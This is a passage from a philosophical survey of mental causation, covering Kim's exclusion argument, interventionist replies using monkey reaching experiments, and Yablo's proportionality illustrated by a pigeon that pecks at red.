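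Dualists, who believe that the mind is not physical, cannot say this. On their view, a law of nature links the firing to the decision, and that law could fail once while everything physical stayed the same. Given completeness, the arm would still rise. As Bennett notes, Loewer had given a very similar argument. Bennett therefore thinks that the exclusion argument creates a serious problem for dualists but gives physicalists no reason to identify decisions with brain states.

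This view implies that the decision has no causal power independent of the physical facts. Bennett accepts this and thinks that any physicalist must. Kertész is less convinced, and argues that only people who reject the completeness of physics can allow effects to be overdetermined by causes at different levels. Bennett's test seems to answer the comparison with firing squads, but it will not satisfy those who think a cause has to contribute something of its own, which is a view about the nature of causation.

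### Production and dependence

In *Two Concepts of Causation*, Hall distinguishes two relations that people call causation. One event *depends* on another if it would not have happened without the other. One event *produces* another if it helps bring it about, which many philosophers understand as a connected process that transfers energy. Either relation can hold without the other. When two children throw rocks that hit a window at the same moment, each rock helps produce the break, but the break depends on neither, because either rock alone would have broken the window. When a gardener forgets to water a plant and it dies, the death depends on the omission, although no process runs from the gardener to the plant.

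The exclusion argument is most tempting if causation is production. If the neurons supply all the energy that goes into moving Ruth's arm, the decision seems to have nothing left to contribute. But the movement can still depend on the decision. Her arm would have stayed down if she had not decided to vote, and this can be true whatever her neurons contributed. Loewer therefore blamed the problem on treating causation as production. Kim agreed that he had production in mind but held that the argument does not require it.

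Kim had two reasons to think that decisions must be productive causes. First, an agent has to bring the movement about, and it is not enough for the movement to accompany a decision. Second, he complained that dependence theorists assert that the arm would have stayed down without the decision but do not explain why. A moving car's shadows illustrate his concern, since one shadow regularly follows another but the car produces both.

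But the shadows are a poor analogy for Ruth's decision. If someone lit up the patch of road under the first shadow, the second would still appear, so the second does not depend on the first. Nobody could remove Ruth's decision and leave its realiser in place. Interventionist replies to Kim start from this difference.

Production may also be too strict a standard for the neurons. In a resting muscle, a protein covers the places where one set of filaments would grip another. A nerve signal releases calcium, which makes the protein move aside, and the muscle contracts using energy it had already stored. The nerve starts the contraction by removing an obstacle, which is not production if production requires an unbroken transfer of energy. By that standard, Ruth's neurons do not cause her arm to rise either, and Kim would need another reason to count them, rather than her decision, as the cause.

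Bennett agrees that the idea of causation as production is often in the background but denies that giving it up solves the problem. People who define causation as dependence also accept that two bullets from a firing squad can each be enough to cause a death, so they too must explain how such a death differs from Ruth's movement. Only the close relation between her decision and the neural firing can explain the difference. The argument from dependence shows that the decision can be a cause, and Bennett's test shows that counting it as one does not make every action a coincidence of two causes.

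### Do people share Kim's intuitions?

Kim wrote that the exclusion of coarse causes follows from "a perfectly intuitive and ordinary understanding of the causal relation". Blanchard, Murray and Lombrozo tested this on Americans recruited online in *Experiments on Causal Exclusion*. Because many people may not believe that the mind is physical, the researchers asked about invented plants and rocks on a fictional planet. In one scenario, lizards that eat a plant called a yorgi develop arteritis, or small tears in the arteries. Some participants read that all yorgis consist of heavy alpha-molecules, which crack the artery walls by bumping into them. Others read that yorgis consist either of alpha-molecules or of pointed beta-molecules, which tear the walls with their edges.

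In the first experiment, 68 people learned that a lizard fell ill after eating a yorgi made of alpha-molecules. They had to choose whether the plant caused arteritis because it was a yorgi or because of its molecules. Kim's view implies that the molecules, rather than being a yorgi, should count as the cause when yorgis have two kinds of realiser. But participants clearly favoured the molecules only when there was one kind, and showed no significant preference when there were two. The results were the same among all 68 participants and among the 52 who agreed that a yorgi is nothing more than an assemblage of its molecules.

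A forced choice cannot show whether people think the two causes compete. The second experiment, with 322 participants, therefore added the option that both answers were true, and varied whether the question was about what "made the difference", "caused" or "physically produced" the effect. In the third, with 218 participants, arteritis also had two realisers, stretched artery walls (caused by alpha-molecules) and tiny holes in the walls (caused by beta-molecules). Participants read about a lizard that ate a yorgi made of beta-molecules and developed holes, then said what explained the arteritis and, separately, what explained the holes. The table shows the percentage who gave each answer, among participants who read about two kinds of yorgi or rock and accepted that these are nothing more than their molecules or particles.

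| Effect and answer | "Made the difference" | "Caused" | "Physically produced" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment 2, arteritis or a rock's buzzing: both | 54.8 | 70.0 | 77.4 |
| Experiment 2: only the molecules or particles | 22.6 | 10.0 | 12.9 |
| Experiment 3, arteritis: both | 52.2 | 64.0 | 64.7 |
| Experiment 3, arteritis: only the molecules | 30.4 | 16.0 | 29.4 |
| Experiment 3, holes: both | 34.8 | 28.0 | 23.5 |
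| Experiment 3, holes: only the molecules | 65.2 | 64.0 | 70.6 |

For the coarse effects, most people accepted both causes, even when asked about physical production. In the second experiment, people were more likely to credit *only* the coarse cause when there were two kinds of realiser, though this was still a minority answer. It is roughly the position of the philosophers Christian List and Peter Menzies.

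Participants' answers about the holes are more favourable to Kim. Most thought that only the molecules caused the holes, so they did exclude the coarse cause of a fine effect. These answers also fit a dependence account, because a yorgi of the other kind would have caused arteritis without any holes. But Kim also needs the premise that whatever causes arteritis does so by causing its realiser, here the holes. Many participants accepted that being a yorgi caused the arteritis but denied that it caused the holes.

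These results count against Kim's claim that his premises are part of the ordinary idea of causation. The premises could still be true without being obvious, and Kim could defend exclusion on other grounds. The results also do not show that double causation is harmless, because a participant can tick "both" without having thought about overdetermination. Blanchard and colleagues point out that their materials were tightly controlled, with only two realisers and a clear mechanism for each. People might be less willing to count the realisers as causes when there are many of them and the mechanism is hard to explain, as when higher interest rates bring down inflation.

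## Monkeys reaching for a target: intervening on an intention

Ruth's decision to raise her arm was an invented example, but neuroscientists have read intentions to move from the brains of monkeys. *Cognitive Control Signals for Neural Prosthetics* (Musallam, Corneil and colleagues, 2004) reports recordings from neurons in three monkeys, made in Richard Andersen's laboratory at the California Institute of Technology. The laboratory hoped to build devices that paralysed people could control by intending to move. Philosophers took up the recordings because they show in some detail how an intention relates to its neural realisers, which the exclusion argument treats as rival causes.

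### Reading a goal from firing rates

When a monkey sees fruit and reaches for it, signals pass from the visual areas through the parietal and premotor cortex to the motor cortex. Earlier work on devices controlled by brain activity had mostly decoded the hand's path from the motor cortex. Musallam and colleagues instead used the parietal reach region, an earlier stage whose activity reflects the goal of a reach, such as the location of the fruit. A device that receives the goal can compute a path to it. The parietal reach region is active even when an animal plans a reach and then holds still, so the monkeys could move a cursor without moving their arms. According to a patent application by Musallam, Andersen and colleagues, the researchers could also tell from the recordings how valuable a reward the animal expected.

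A computer program learned which firing patterns went with which reaches. It could then predict with 67.5 percent accuracy which of eight targets a monkey would reach for, according to the experimental result cited in *Non-Reductive Physicalism and the Limits of the Exclusion Principle* (List and Menzies, 2009). Guessing would succeed 12.5 percent of the time. The electrodes recorded only a small sample of neurons, so the program's errors do not show that a third of the monkeys' intentions failed to produce the intended reach.

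The signals were average firing rates. A neuron that fires ten times in half a second has a rate of 20 spikes per second, whether the spikes are evenly spaced or bunched together. Many different sequences of spikes can therefore have the same rates, and each intention goes with a distinctive pattern of rates. This makes the intention a coarse-grained variable, realised on a given occasion by the exact sequence of spikes.

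### One intention, many firing patterns

Suppose a monkey intends to reach for the fruit on its left, and the firing pattern *N*1 realises this intention. Patterns *N*2 and *N*3 would have realised the same intention. Woodward (2008), in *Mental Causation and Neural Mechanisms*, used the recordings to ask whether the intention or *N*1 caused the reach. If *N*2 had occurred instead, the monkey would still have reached left. The reach would have been different only if the firing had changed enough to realise a different intention. Naming *N*1 as the cause wrongly suggests that the reach depended on that exact sequence of spikes.

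This argument assumes that every pattern that realises the intention would produce the same reach, which is an instance of conditional irrelevance. The recordings only partly support this assumption. Nobody set the neurons to *N*1 and then to *N*2 to compare the results. A program predicted reaches from average rates with 67.5 percent accuracy, which shows that those rates carry much of the relevant information, but other features of the firing may also matter. The cursor is an easier case than the arm, because if the program that controls it uses only average rates, two sequences with the same rates must move it to the same place.

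The assumption also depends on what counts as the same reach. Two patterns might both send the hand to the left-hand target but at slightly different speeds. The intention could then determine which target the monkey reaches for without determining exactly how its arm moves.

### When the coarse cause excludes the fine one

List and Menzies turned this line of thought into a definition. The presence of *F* makes a difference to the presence of *G* if and only if both of these conditions hold:

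1. In every relevantly similar situation in which *F* is present, *G* is present.
2. In every relevantly similar situation in which *F* is absent, *G* is absent.

They illustrate it with a drug that cures patients only at doses of 150 mg or more. Suppose a patient takes 150 mg and recovers. "More than 50 mg" fails the first condition, because a patient who takes 100 mg stays ill. "Exactly 150 mg" fails the second, because a patient who takes 200 mg also recovers. "At least 150 mg" meets both, so it made the difference.

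Similarly, the monkey's intention meets both conditions, while *N*1 fails the second, because without *N*1 another pattern could have realised the intention and produced the reach. *N*1 is sufficient for the reach but does not cause it. List and Menzies point out that sufficiency is a poor guide to causation. A man's taking a contraceptive pill is sufficient for his not becoming pregnant, but it makes no difference, since he would not have become pregnant without it.

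List and Menzies replace "sufficient cause" in Kim's exclusion principle with "difference-making cause" and ask whether a coarse variable and its realiser can both make a difference to the same effect. They prove that the answer varies from case to case:

| What other patterns for the same intention would do | What makes the difference |
|---|---|
| One of them would have occurred if *N*1 had not, and the monkey would still have reached | The intention only |
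| They would not produce the reach, and they could have occurred as easily as *N*1 | *N*1 only |
| They would not produce the reach, and they could have occurred only if circumstances had been less like the actual ones | Both |

In the top row, the coarse cause excludes the fine one, which reverses Kim's conclusion. List and Menzies call this downwards exclusion. They call a relation like this realisation-insensitive, meaning that the effect would survive a small change in how the cause is realised. The middle row shows Kim's kind of exclusion, and would describe a monkey that made some highly specific movement only when *N*1 occurred.

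List and Menzies think that the top row is typical of the special sciences, because scientists usually expect a higher-level causal relation to hold however its cause is realised. This claim is partly about which situations scientists treat as relevantly similar, not only about how brains work. Woodward's more permissive definition does not yield exclusion, because it also counts the variable that records the firing pattern as a cause of the reach. Some changes to that variable, such as a change to a pattern for reaching right, would alter the reach. Woodward can therefore agree with List and Menzies about everything the monkey would do and still disagree with them about whether its neurons count as a cause.

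Jäger (2021), in *List and Menzies on High-Level Causation*, objects that their second condition counts some overly detailed events as causes. Jäger borrows an example from Stephen Yablo in which Socrates guzzles the hemlock that kills him. Drinking it slowly would have killed him too, so the guzzling seems irrelevant. But if Socrates was such a sloppy drinker that he would not have drunk the hemlock at all without guzzling it, then his death depends on the guzzling, and the guzzling passes the test. Likewise, if the monkey would have formed no intention without *N*1, then *N*1 would count as a cause of the reach, although its exact details matter no more than before.

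To fix this, Jäger asks what would have happened if the intention had been present without *N*1, however unlikely that was. The monkey would still have reached, so *N*1 was not required. The test must exclude artificial causes such as "the monkey has the intention or a spasm moves its arm". Otherwise the intention would fail the test too, because the spasm would move the arm without it. On Jäger's account, a coarse variable and its realiser never both cause the same effect, and sometimes only the coarse variable does.

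Jäger also objects to how List and Menzies measure similarity. On the standard theory of such conditionals, no other situation is as similar to the actual one as the actual one itself, so the first condition would hold automatically whenever *F* and *G* are both present. To avoid this, List and Menzies let other situations count as equally close, but Jäger says nothing in their theory determines which ones. This matters because the middle and bottom rows of the table differ only in how close the other patterns are.

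### Baumgartner's objection

All this assumes that somebody could intervene on an intention. The philosopher Michael Baumgartner argued in papers of 2009 and 2010 that, on Woodward's own definitions, nobody could. His argument runs as follows:

1. If the intention causes the reach, some possible intervention on the intention would change the reach.
2. An intervention must affect the reach only through the intention, and must not be correlated with causes of the reach that lie on other routes.
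3. The intention supervenes on the neurons, so anything that changes the intention also changes the firing pattern.
4. The firing pattern causes the reach.
5. Supervenience is not causation, so the route through the firing pattern does not pass through the intention.
6. Whatever changes the intention therefore also affects the reach by another route, and so is not an intervention on the intention.
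7. Therefore the intention does not cause the reach.

Unlike Kim's argument, this one does not assume that every physical event has a sufficient physical cause, or that overdetermination is rare. It also applies far beyond the mind, since by the same reasoning the average interest rate in Eastfield would not cause anything either.

### Are the neurons a confounder?

A confounder is a separate cause that can mislead an experimenter, as the placebo effect can. Woodward holds that an intervention on a coarse variable also changes its realiser, and he replies that the neurons are not a confounder of the intention. His 2015 paper, *Interventionism and Causal Exclusion*, makes this explicit by revising his definition of an intervention. The rule against other routes still covers causes and correlated variables, but not variables related to the intention by supervenience or by definition.

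An example from Vera Hoffmann-Kolss's chapter in the collection edited by Robertson and Wilson shows why the rule should have this limit. Suppose a botanist wants to know whether more than 70 millimetres of rain in a month makes a plant grow. It would be pointless to require the botanist to change whether rainfall exceeds 70 millimetres while keeping the exact amount of rain the same, because the exact amount determines whether it exceeds 70 millimetres. By contrast, an experimenter can separate a pill from a patient's belief in it.

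Woodward calls the underlying requirement independent fixability. A set of variables meets it if interventions could set each variable to any of its values while setting the others to any of theirs. The two lenders' rates, *n* and *s*, meet this requirement. Adding their average, *R*, makes the set fail it, because nobody can set *n* and *s* to 5 and *R* to 7. An intention and the firing pattern that realises it also fail it.

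Brad Weslake builds this requirement into the definition of an intervention in another chapter of the same book. On the original definition, a route that bypasses the intention counts against an intervention even if the model under discussion leaves it out. On Weslake's definition, the route counts only if it appears in some model that also contains the intention, the reach and the intervention. Every model must satisfy independent fixability, so no model contains both the intention and a firing pattern that guarantees it. The route through the neurons therefore doesn't count, and step 6 of Baumgartner's argument fails. Weslake defends the change by appealing to the idea behind interventionism, that causal claims describe the results of ideal experiments. An experimenter has to control for a variable only if it could vary independently of the one under test.

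This defence does not help dualists. If the mind is not physical, it is metaphysically possible to change the intention without changing the neurons, so the neurons *are* a potential confounder. If the neurons are a sufficient cause of the reach, an experimenter who held them fixed would find that changing the intention had no effect on it. Bennett reached a similar conclusion about dualism by a different argument.

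The result depends on the sense in which two variables cannot vary independently. Rellihan (2024), in *Functionalism, interventionism, and higher-order causation*, reads Woodward's condition as also covering what the laws of nature rule out. On that reading, dualists who believe in laws linking mind and brain could use the same defence. But Hoffmann-Kolss points out that the laws of physics tie a pendulum's period to its length. If such ties kept variables out of the same model, length could not count as a cause of period. Weslake's definition avoids this by excluding only variables with ties stronger than laws of nature, so it relies on a distinction, which some philosophers reject, between natural necessity and a stronger kind.

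### The glass of water

Hoffmann-Kolss finds a worse problem in the simpler strategy of exempting from control every variable on which the cause supervenes. In her example, someone with a headache takes an ineffective drug with a large glass of water, and the water relieves the headache. To test the drug, a researcher must hold the amount of water fixed. But we can define an artificial variable, "match", which records whether the person took both the drug and the water or neither, as opposed to only one of them. The value of "match" and whether the person drank the water together determine whether the person took the drug. So taking the drug supervenes on "match" and the water together, though not on either alone. The rule therefore exempts the water from control, and the ineffective drug appears to cure headaches.

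Nearly any confounder can escape control through a similar trick. Banning variables built from others in the model would not prevent this, because Hoffmann-Kolss constructs examples that get around the ban. Supervenience alone cannot distinguish the neurons, which make up the intention, from the glass of water, which does not make up the taking of the drug. She suggests allowing an exemption only where one variable *grounds* another, meaning that the second holds in virtue of the first, or admitting only variables that stand for reasonably natural properties. Either way, the reply to Baumgartner needs a theory of which properties make up which others, and interventionism does not supply one.

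She does not conclude that scientists should avoid mixed models, which contain both causal and supervenience relations. Large models in the life and social sciences often include causes at several levels, and some of their variables will supervene on others.

### When a mental state depends on more than the brain

Weslake admits that his solution leaves a difficulty. The discussion so far has assumed that the firing pattern is enough to fix the intention, but many philosophers hold that what a thought is about also depends on the thinker's surroundings or history. If so, two monkeys with identical neurons might have different intentions because one has lived among real fruit and the other among convincing replicas. The neurons would then fix the intention only in combination with the surroundings.

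A model may then contain both the intention and the neurons. If an experimenter holds the neurons fixed and changes the intention by changing the surroundings, the reach stays the same, so the intention has no effect on the reach in this model. Another model contains the surroundings but not the neurons. If the experimenter holds the surroundings fixed and changes the intention, the neurons change, which changes the reach. Weslake's theory requires only one suitable model in which a variable is a cause, so the intention counts as a cause of the reach.

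But the same reasoning applies to a pocket calculator. The meaning of a circuit state, such as the number seven, depends on both the state and how people interpret it. If the interpretation is held fixed, an experimenter can change the meaning only by changing the circuits, which changes the display. By this reasoning, the meaning causes the display, but Weslake thinks it plainly does not. He also thinks it would be wrong to rule out all cases with this structure, because the presence of air, which depends on oxygen and other gases, has the same structure and does cause a struck match to light. Interventionists still need to explain why intentions are like the presence of air and not like the calculator's meanings.

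### What the probabilities allow

Other critics start from causal Bayes nets, which are graphs of causal arrows combined with probabilities for the variables. Two conditions link the arrows to the probabilities. Under the causal Markov condition, a variable is statistically independent of everything except its effects, given its direct causes. Under the minimality condition, deleting any arrow from the graph would violate the Markov condition.

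In a 2017 paper, Alexander Gebharter drew arrows for supervenience as well as causation and argued that these rules support Kim. Knowing the firing pattern is enough to know the intention, so the intention supplies no further information about the reach. If the pattern already has an arrow to the reach, an arrow from the intention is unnecessary, so minimality rules it out.

Stern and Eva (2020) object in *Antireductionist Interventionism* that this argument relies on two hidden assumptions. The first is about which sets of variables are appropriate for finding causes at several levels, since Gebharter's set includes both the intention and its realiser. The second is about how to get from a graph to a claim about what causes what. If one suitable model is enough to make the intention a cause, as Weslake holds, then a missing arrow in a different model does not show that the intention causes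 nothing.

The argument is also limited because its two rules do not favour the neurons over the intention when conditional irrelevance holds exactly. Suppose that *N*1 and *N*2 both realise the intention to reach left, and that each leads to a left reach 90 percent of the time. Given *N*1, the intention adds no information about the reach, but given the intention, the pattern adds none either. The probabilities therefore fit equally well with Gebharter's graph and with one whose only arrow into the reach comes from the intention. If *N*2 led to a left reach only half the time, the reach would depend on the pattern even given the intention, and the graph would need an arrow from the pattern.

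### Swapping one variable for the other

Gebharter and Sekatskaya (2024), in *Mental causation, interventionism, and probabilistic supervenience*, offer a version of Baumgartner's argument that never puts the intention and the neurons in the same set of variables. With a stimulating electrode as the means of changing the intention, it goes like this:

1. Suppose that the intention causes the reach. Then some independently fixable set contains both of them, and in it an intervention with the electrode changes the reach by changing the intention.
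2. Replace the intention in this set with the firing pattern. The new set is independently fixable too, and an intervention on the pattern changes the reach. So the pattern causes the reach.
3. Make the same replacement in a set that contains the electrode and the intention. This shows that the electrode causes the firing pattern.
4. The electrode therefore affects the reach through the pattern as well as through the intention, and it never changes the intention without changing the pattern.
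5. The definition of an intervention rules this out, so the electrode does not intervene on the intention after all, which contradicts the first step.

Independent fixability alone does not block this argument, because every set used in the argument satisfies that requirement. Weslake's definition does block it, because the route through the pattern appears only in sets that leave out the intention. The dispute is over whether such a route can count as bypassing the intention. Gebharter and Sekatskaya think it can, because they define interventions in terms of what causes what in any suitable set.

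They also report an objection that Baumgartner made in 2018. If Woodward allows interventions that change the intention and the neurons together, no experiment can show whether the effect came through the intention, the neurons or both. This is a serious problem if the two are separate causal routes that might each contribute to the effect. If the intention consists in those neurons on that occasion, there are no separate contributions to distinguish.

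Gebharter and Sekatskaya themselves propose weakening supervenience, so that a brain state makes some intentions more likely than others without determining which one occurs. In their numerical model, a given mental state has a probability of 0.75, 0.5, 0.25 or 0, depending on which of four physical states occurs. Someone could then change the mental state without changing the physical state, which would be an intervention in the original sense. But if the monkey's neurons are a sufficient cause of its reach, changing only the intention would not affect the reach. Gebharter and Sekatskaya think one could either deny that physical events always have sufficient physical causes or accept that mental states cause only other mental states, in which case the intention would not be a cause of the reach.

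### Intentions defined by their effects

Rellihan accepts Woodward's framework and argues that it raises a problem for functionalism, the view that a mental state is defined by its causal role. The argument applies to the version that identifies pain with the property of having *some* state that plays the role of pain. It does not apply to Kim's reduction, which identifies each pain with the state that plays the role.

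Part of the objection concerns independent fixability. Philosophers usually use the firing of nerve fibres called C-fibres as their example of the neural state behind pain. This firing is distinct from the wincing it produces, but it amounts to pain only in a nervous system that connects it to wincing and the other typical effects. The firing guarantees pain only together with these connections, so pain is not clearly distinct enough from its typical effects to cause them. Rellihan also argues that functional states fail conditional irrelevance, because different realisers of the same state can have different effects. This second failure would not stop pain from being a cause in Woodward's minimal sense, but it would leave pain with no causal contribution of its own.

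Other coarse variables, such as temperature, appear to pass both tests, so the argument counts against one theory of what mental states are, not against coarse causes in general. In the monkeys, the parietal reach region can be active when no reach follows, so this activity is distinct from the movement. Someone who identifies an intention with a pattern of average firing rates can therefore avoid Rellihan's objection, but this makes the intention a coarse-grained neural variable, which is closer to reduction than most functionalists want.

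## A pigeon that pecks at red: how much detail a cause should carry

List and Menzies denied that a monkey's exact pattern of neural firing caused its reach, because the pattern was too specific. The idea that a cause can carry too much or too little detail comes from Stephen Yablo, who illustrated it in a 1992 paper with a pigeon called Sophie, trained to peck at targets of any shade of red and at nothing else. One day she sees a scarlet target and pecks. She would also have pecked at a crimson or maroon target, so "the target was red" seems to explain her pecking better than "the target was scarlet". The requirement that a cause carry the right amount of detail is called proportionality, and Ross thought smoking met it better than its separate ingredients did.

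### Required and enough

Scarlet is a specific way of being red, and red is a specific way of being coloured. Yablo's definition compares a property with the less specific properties it falls under and the more specific ones that fall under it. As Woodward reports it, a property *C* is proportional to an effect if and only if it meets two conditions:

- *C* is required. Take any less specific property that *C* falls under. If that property had been present without *C*, the effect would not have occurred.
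- *C* is enough. Take any more specific property that falls under *C*. If *C* had been present without it, the effect would still have occurred.

Sophie would have pecked at any shade of red and ignored a target of any other colour. Red is therefore both required and enough for her peck, while scarlet is not required and being coloured is not enough. McDonnell (2016), in *Causal exclusion and the limits of proportionality*, adds a second pigeon, Alice, who pecks only at scarlet. For Alice, scarlet is proportional and red is not enough, so proportionality does not always favour the coarser description.

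The definition compares a cause only with more and less specific versions of itself. Between the target and the peck, a signal travels along Sophie's optic nerve. If the signal had somehow occurred without a red target, she would still have pecked, so next to the signal the target's colour looks unnecessary. In *Superproportionality and Mind-Body Relations*, Yablo gives the name superproportionality to the demand that a cause survive comparison with every other candidate. He rejects it because some event always comes between a cause and a later effect, so under this demand no cause could come before its effect.

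Yablo adds a rough calculation. Suppose there are *n* candidate causes, and each must pass two tests against every rival, with an even chance of passing each test. A candidate has a one in four chance of surviving one rival and a (1/4)ⁿ⁻¹ chance of surviving them all. If the outcomes are independent, the probability that every candidate fails is (1 − (1/4)ⁿ⁻¹)ⁿ. This probability is 56 percent with two candidates and 98 percent with five, so superproportionality would usually leave an effect with no cause.

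### A false claim or a poor explanation

Philosophers disagree about what is wrong with the claim "the target's scarlet colour caused the peck". If a causal claim must be proportional to be true, this one is false. If proportionality is instead a mark of a good explanation, the claim is true but explains the peck less well than "the target's red colour caused the peck".

It is hard to tell whether Yablo thinks a cause must be proportional. The Brains Blog's *Proportionality* (2021) attributes to him the view that the scarlet claim is false, and in the paper on superproportionality he writes that something is a cause *only if* it is proportional. But Rubenstein's *Proportionality in Causation, Part I* (2024) points to a 1992 passage in which Yablo denies that proportionality is necessary for causation and treats it as a reason to prefer one candidate cause to another.

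Woodward takes the scarlet claim to be true because it meets his minimal condition for causation: changing the target from scarlet to blue would have stopped the peck. A stricter definition that he considers would make the claim false, because Sophie still pecks at some targets that are not scarlet. He distinguishes claims that assert a dependence that does not exist from claims that leave out one that does. The scarlet claim has the second fault, since it leaves out that Sophie also pecks at crimson. Woodward treats proportionality as a matter of degree and of explanation, because how much of the pattern a claim leaves out can vary by degree, while its truth cannot.

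A third group of philosophers thinks "scarlet caused the peck" can be true but misleading. Thomas Bontly appeals to the expectation that speakers give as much information as their listeners need and no more, so saying "scarlet" suggests that the shade mattered. Rubenstein reports an objection by Cei Maslen, who doubts that the more specific claim is always more informative. If causes are sufficient for their effects, "red caused the peck" implies that any red would have caused it, which "scarlet caused the peck" does not.

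### Two counterexamples to a one-to-one match

Yablo defined proportionality for properties. In 2010 Woodward proposed a version for variables, which can have many values. A causal claim is proportional, on this version, to the extent that it (a) conveys accurate information about when each state of the effect will occur and (b) does not distinguish between states of the cause that make no difference to the effect.

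Franklin-Hall (2014), in *High-Level Explanation and the Interventionist's 'Variables Problem'*, reads this as requiring a one-to-one match between the values of the cause and the values of the effect. A variable with the values "red" and "not red" matches "peck" and "no peck" in this way, but a variable with a separate value for every shade does not, since scarlet and crimson both correspond to pecking. So far, the requirement favors the coarse variable.

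But Franklin-Hall then describes a variable with only two values, scarlet and cyan. Sophie pecks at scarlet and ignores cyan, so the match is again one-to-one, although both values are exact shades. Such a variable can be built for any effect by pairing the exact state that occurred with any one exact state that would have prevented the effect. In case colour is a misleading example, she also imagines a pigeon that pecks whenever an object of at least 20 grams is on its back. A variable with the values "30 grams" and "10 grams" passes the test as easily as one with the values "at least 20 grams" and "under 20 grams".

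Franklin-Hall argues that Woodward's 2010 formulation cannot establish that red explains the peck better than scarlet does. She doesn't conclude that the two explain it equally well. Her example doesn't undermine Yablo's definition, because that definition compares scarlet with red directly, whatever the alternative to scarlet may be.

The other counterexample is a mathematical function. Sober and Shapiro, in *Against proportionality*, criticise the requirement that a cause say no more than is necessary to bring about its effect. They imagine a variable *Y* that depends on *X* in such a way that *X* = 3 and *X* = 22 both give *Y* = 6, while other values of *X* give other values of *Y*. One function of this kind is

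*Y* = 6 + (*X* − 3)(*X* − 22).

Suppose somebody sets *X* to 3, and *Y* becomes 6. *X* didn't need to be 3, since 22 would have had the same effect. If a causal claim had to be proportional in this sense to be true, "*X* = 3 caused *Y* = 6" would be false. Yet with *X* at 4, *Y* would have been −12, so the value of *X* made a difference. Real causes are often like this. A plant may reach the same height with too little water as with too much, but a gardener who finds a stunted plant in dry soil can still blame the drought.

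This example therefore refutes the view that a true causal claim must name only what the effect required. It also refutes clause (b) of Woodward's 2010 formulation, even if that clause is only a standard for good explanations. A relation in which two causes lead to the same result is no less explanatory than one in which each cause has a different result.

### Showing more of the pattern

Woodward accepted both counterexamples and replaced his formulation in 2018. The new principle applies to rival claims about the same effect that use different variables and all meet the minimal condition for causation. Other things being equal, one should prefer the claim that shows more fully how the effect depends on its causes.

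This deals with both examples. Someone who hears only about scarlet and cyan does not learn what Sophie does when she sees crimson or green, so "red or not red" is better. The equation for *Y* shows the whole pattern of dependence, and it doesn't matter that two values of *X* give the same value of *Y*.

The comparison makes sense only for a fixed effect. If Sophie pecks harder at darker reds, "red" captures everything that determines whether she pecks, but not everything that determines how hard. Proportionality can then show which colour variable suits each effect, but not which effect to study. *Mental Effects* takes up the reverse question of how finely to describe an effect once the cause is given, and argues that proportionality has not settled it.

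A drawback of the new principle is that it can "license the use of coarse-grained variables", as Woodward puts it, but does not require it. Suppose an investigator uses a variable with a value for every shade and adds a rule that lists which shades make Sophie peck. Woodward concedes that this does as good a job as "red or not red", because it displays the same pattern. His strongest objection is that it is less economical.

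Rubenstein thinks this concession removes any preference for generality. If a platform collapses under any weight above 1,000 kilograms and somebody loads it with 1,600, the coarse explanation is that the load was over 1,000. But the exact load is one value of a variable that covers every possible weight, and an equation for that variable shows everything the coarse explanation does. Woodward doesn't count explanations that exist only in principle, and this still favours coarse ones in practice. But Putnam and Yablo wanted to show that the coarse explanation would be better even if the fine one were available.

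The two explanations differ in whether the sorting of shades is part of the cause variable, as with "red or not red", or part of the rule that connects the cause to the effect, as with the full range of shades. The Brains Blog's *Proportionality and Causal Dependence* raises the question whether people represent the variable and the rule separately or together, and suggests that this would be hard to settle by experiment.

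The fine variable can also be the better choice. Suppose that Sophie pecks at 95 percent of scarlet targets but only 70 percent of crimson ones. "Red" now leaves out a real difference, as "smoking" did when one ingredient was more dangerous than the other, so the revised principle favours the exact shade. The Brains Blog's *Going Against the Grain of Proportionality* describes a tension here. Woodward counts people's actual reasoning as evidence about how they ought to reason, and people often seem to simplify causes even when this loses information.

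### Red, or food, or a tickle

The revised principle also has to face Franklin-Hall's other objection. She had expected defenders of proportionality to reject the variable with two shades on the grounds that a good cause variable should cover all the ways in which the effect might come about. She calls this requirement exhaustivity. Suppose, as seems likely, that Sophie also pecks when somebody offers her food, tickles her chin or stimulates her cerebellum with an electrode. Then consider a variable with these two values:

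- a red target, or food, or a tickle, or electrical stimulation
- none of these

This variable matches pecking one-to-one and covers more possibilities than "red or not red", so a standard that combines the one-to-one match with exhaustivity ranks it above "red". Yablo's definition may have the same problem. If "red or tickled" counts as a less specific property than "red", then red was not required, since a tickle without a red target would also have made Sophie peck.

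The problem is general because nearly every effect has several possible causes. Ecologists might explain a fall in the number of rabbits by a rise in the number of foxes. By the combined standard, they should instead say that there were more foxes, or a flood, or hunters, or an outbreak of rabbit influenza, or an earthquake that collapsed the warrens. Franklin-Hall says that explanations at this level of abstraction suffer from "explanatory hypoxia" because they reveal so little about what happened.

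She considers whether stability could favor less abstract explanations. A red target makes Sophie peck only if there is enough light, and food may do so only if its smell can reach her. The long "or" holds in fewer circumstances than "red" does, because it needs all these background conditions. But one can write the conditions into the variable: a red target in good light, or food in moving air, and so on. No scientist would use the resulting variable, even though it matches the effect one-to-one, covers every possibility and holds in any background.

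Franklin-Hall concludes that interventionists need a restriction on which variables may appear in explanations. One option is to admit only variables that stand for natural properties, but she suspects that philosophers would copy the list of natural properties from the sciences. John Campbell suggests preferring variables that people can control. Talking to someone is an easier way to change what they do than adjusting their neurons, so his proposal would favour psychological explanations of behaviour.

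An example in Rubenstein's *Proportionality in Causation, Part II*, based on work by Verónica Gómez Sánchez, suggests that naturalness is the wrong restriction. Suppose trainers teach a pigeon to peck at both red and yellow things. Physicists then discover that all red and yellow things, and nothing else, reflect a special kind of photon, though the pigeon's eyes do not respond to it. "Red or yellow" now picks out something natural, but it still looks like two causes of pecking joined together.

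Woodward replies to the long "or" by distinguishing variables from their values. A cannonball cannot have a mass of 10 kilograms and a mass of 20 kilograms at the same time, so these are two values of one variable. But a trainer can change the target's colour without changing the tickling, or the tickling without changing the colour. Because the two are independently fixable, they are separate variables, and merging them loses information.

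If Sophie wears a blindfold, a red target no longer makes her peck, but a tickle still does. A model with separate variables can represent this by removing the arrow from colour to pecking and keeping the others. A model with the merged variable cannot, because it has only one arrow. The separate variables show more of the pattern, so they are the better choice under the revised principle. The same reasoning counts against combining the lighting and the target in one variable, because a trainer can change the light without changing the target. Researchers who analyse data also usually include a separate term for each influence on an outcome.

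Woodward adds that the long list concerns what makes Sophie peck in general. If on one occasion she pecked only because she saw a red target, the fact that a tickle would also have made her peck is arguably irrelevant to that peck.

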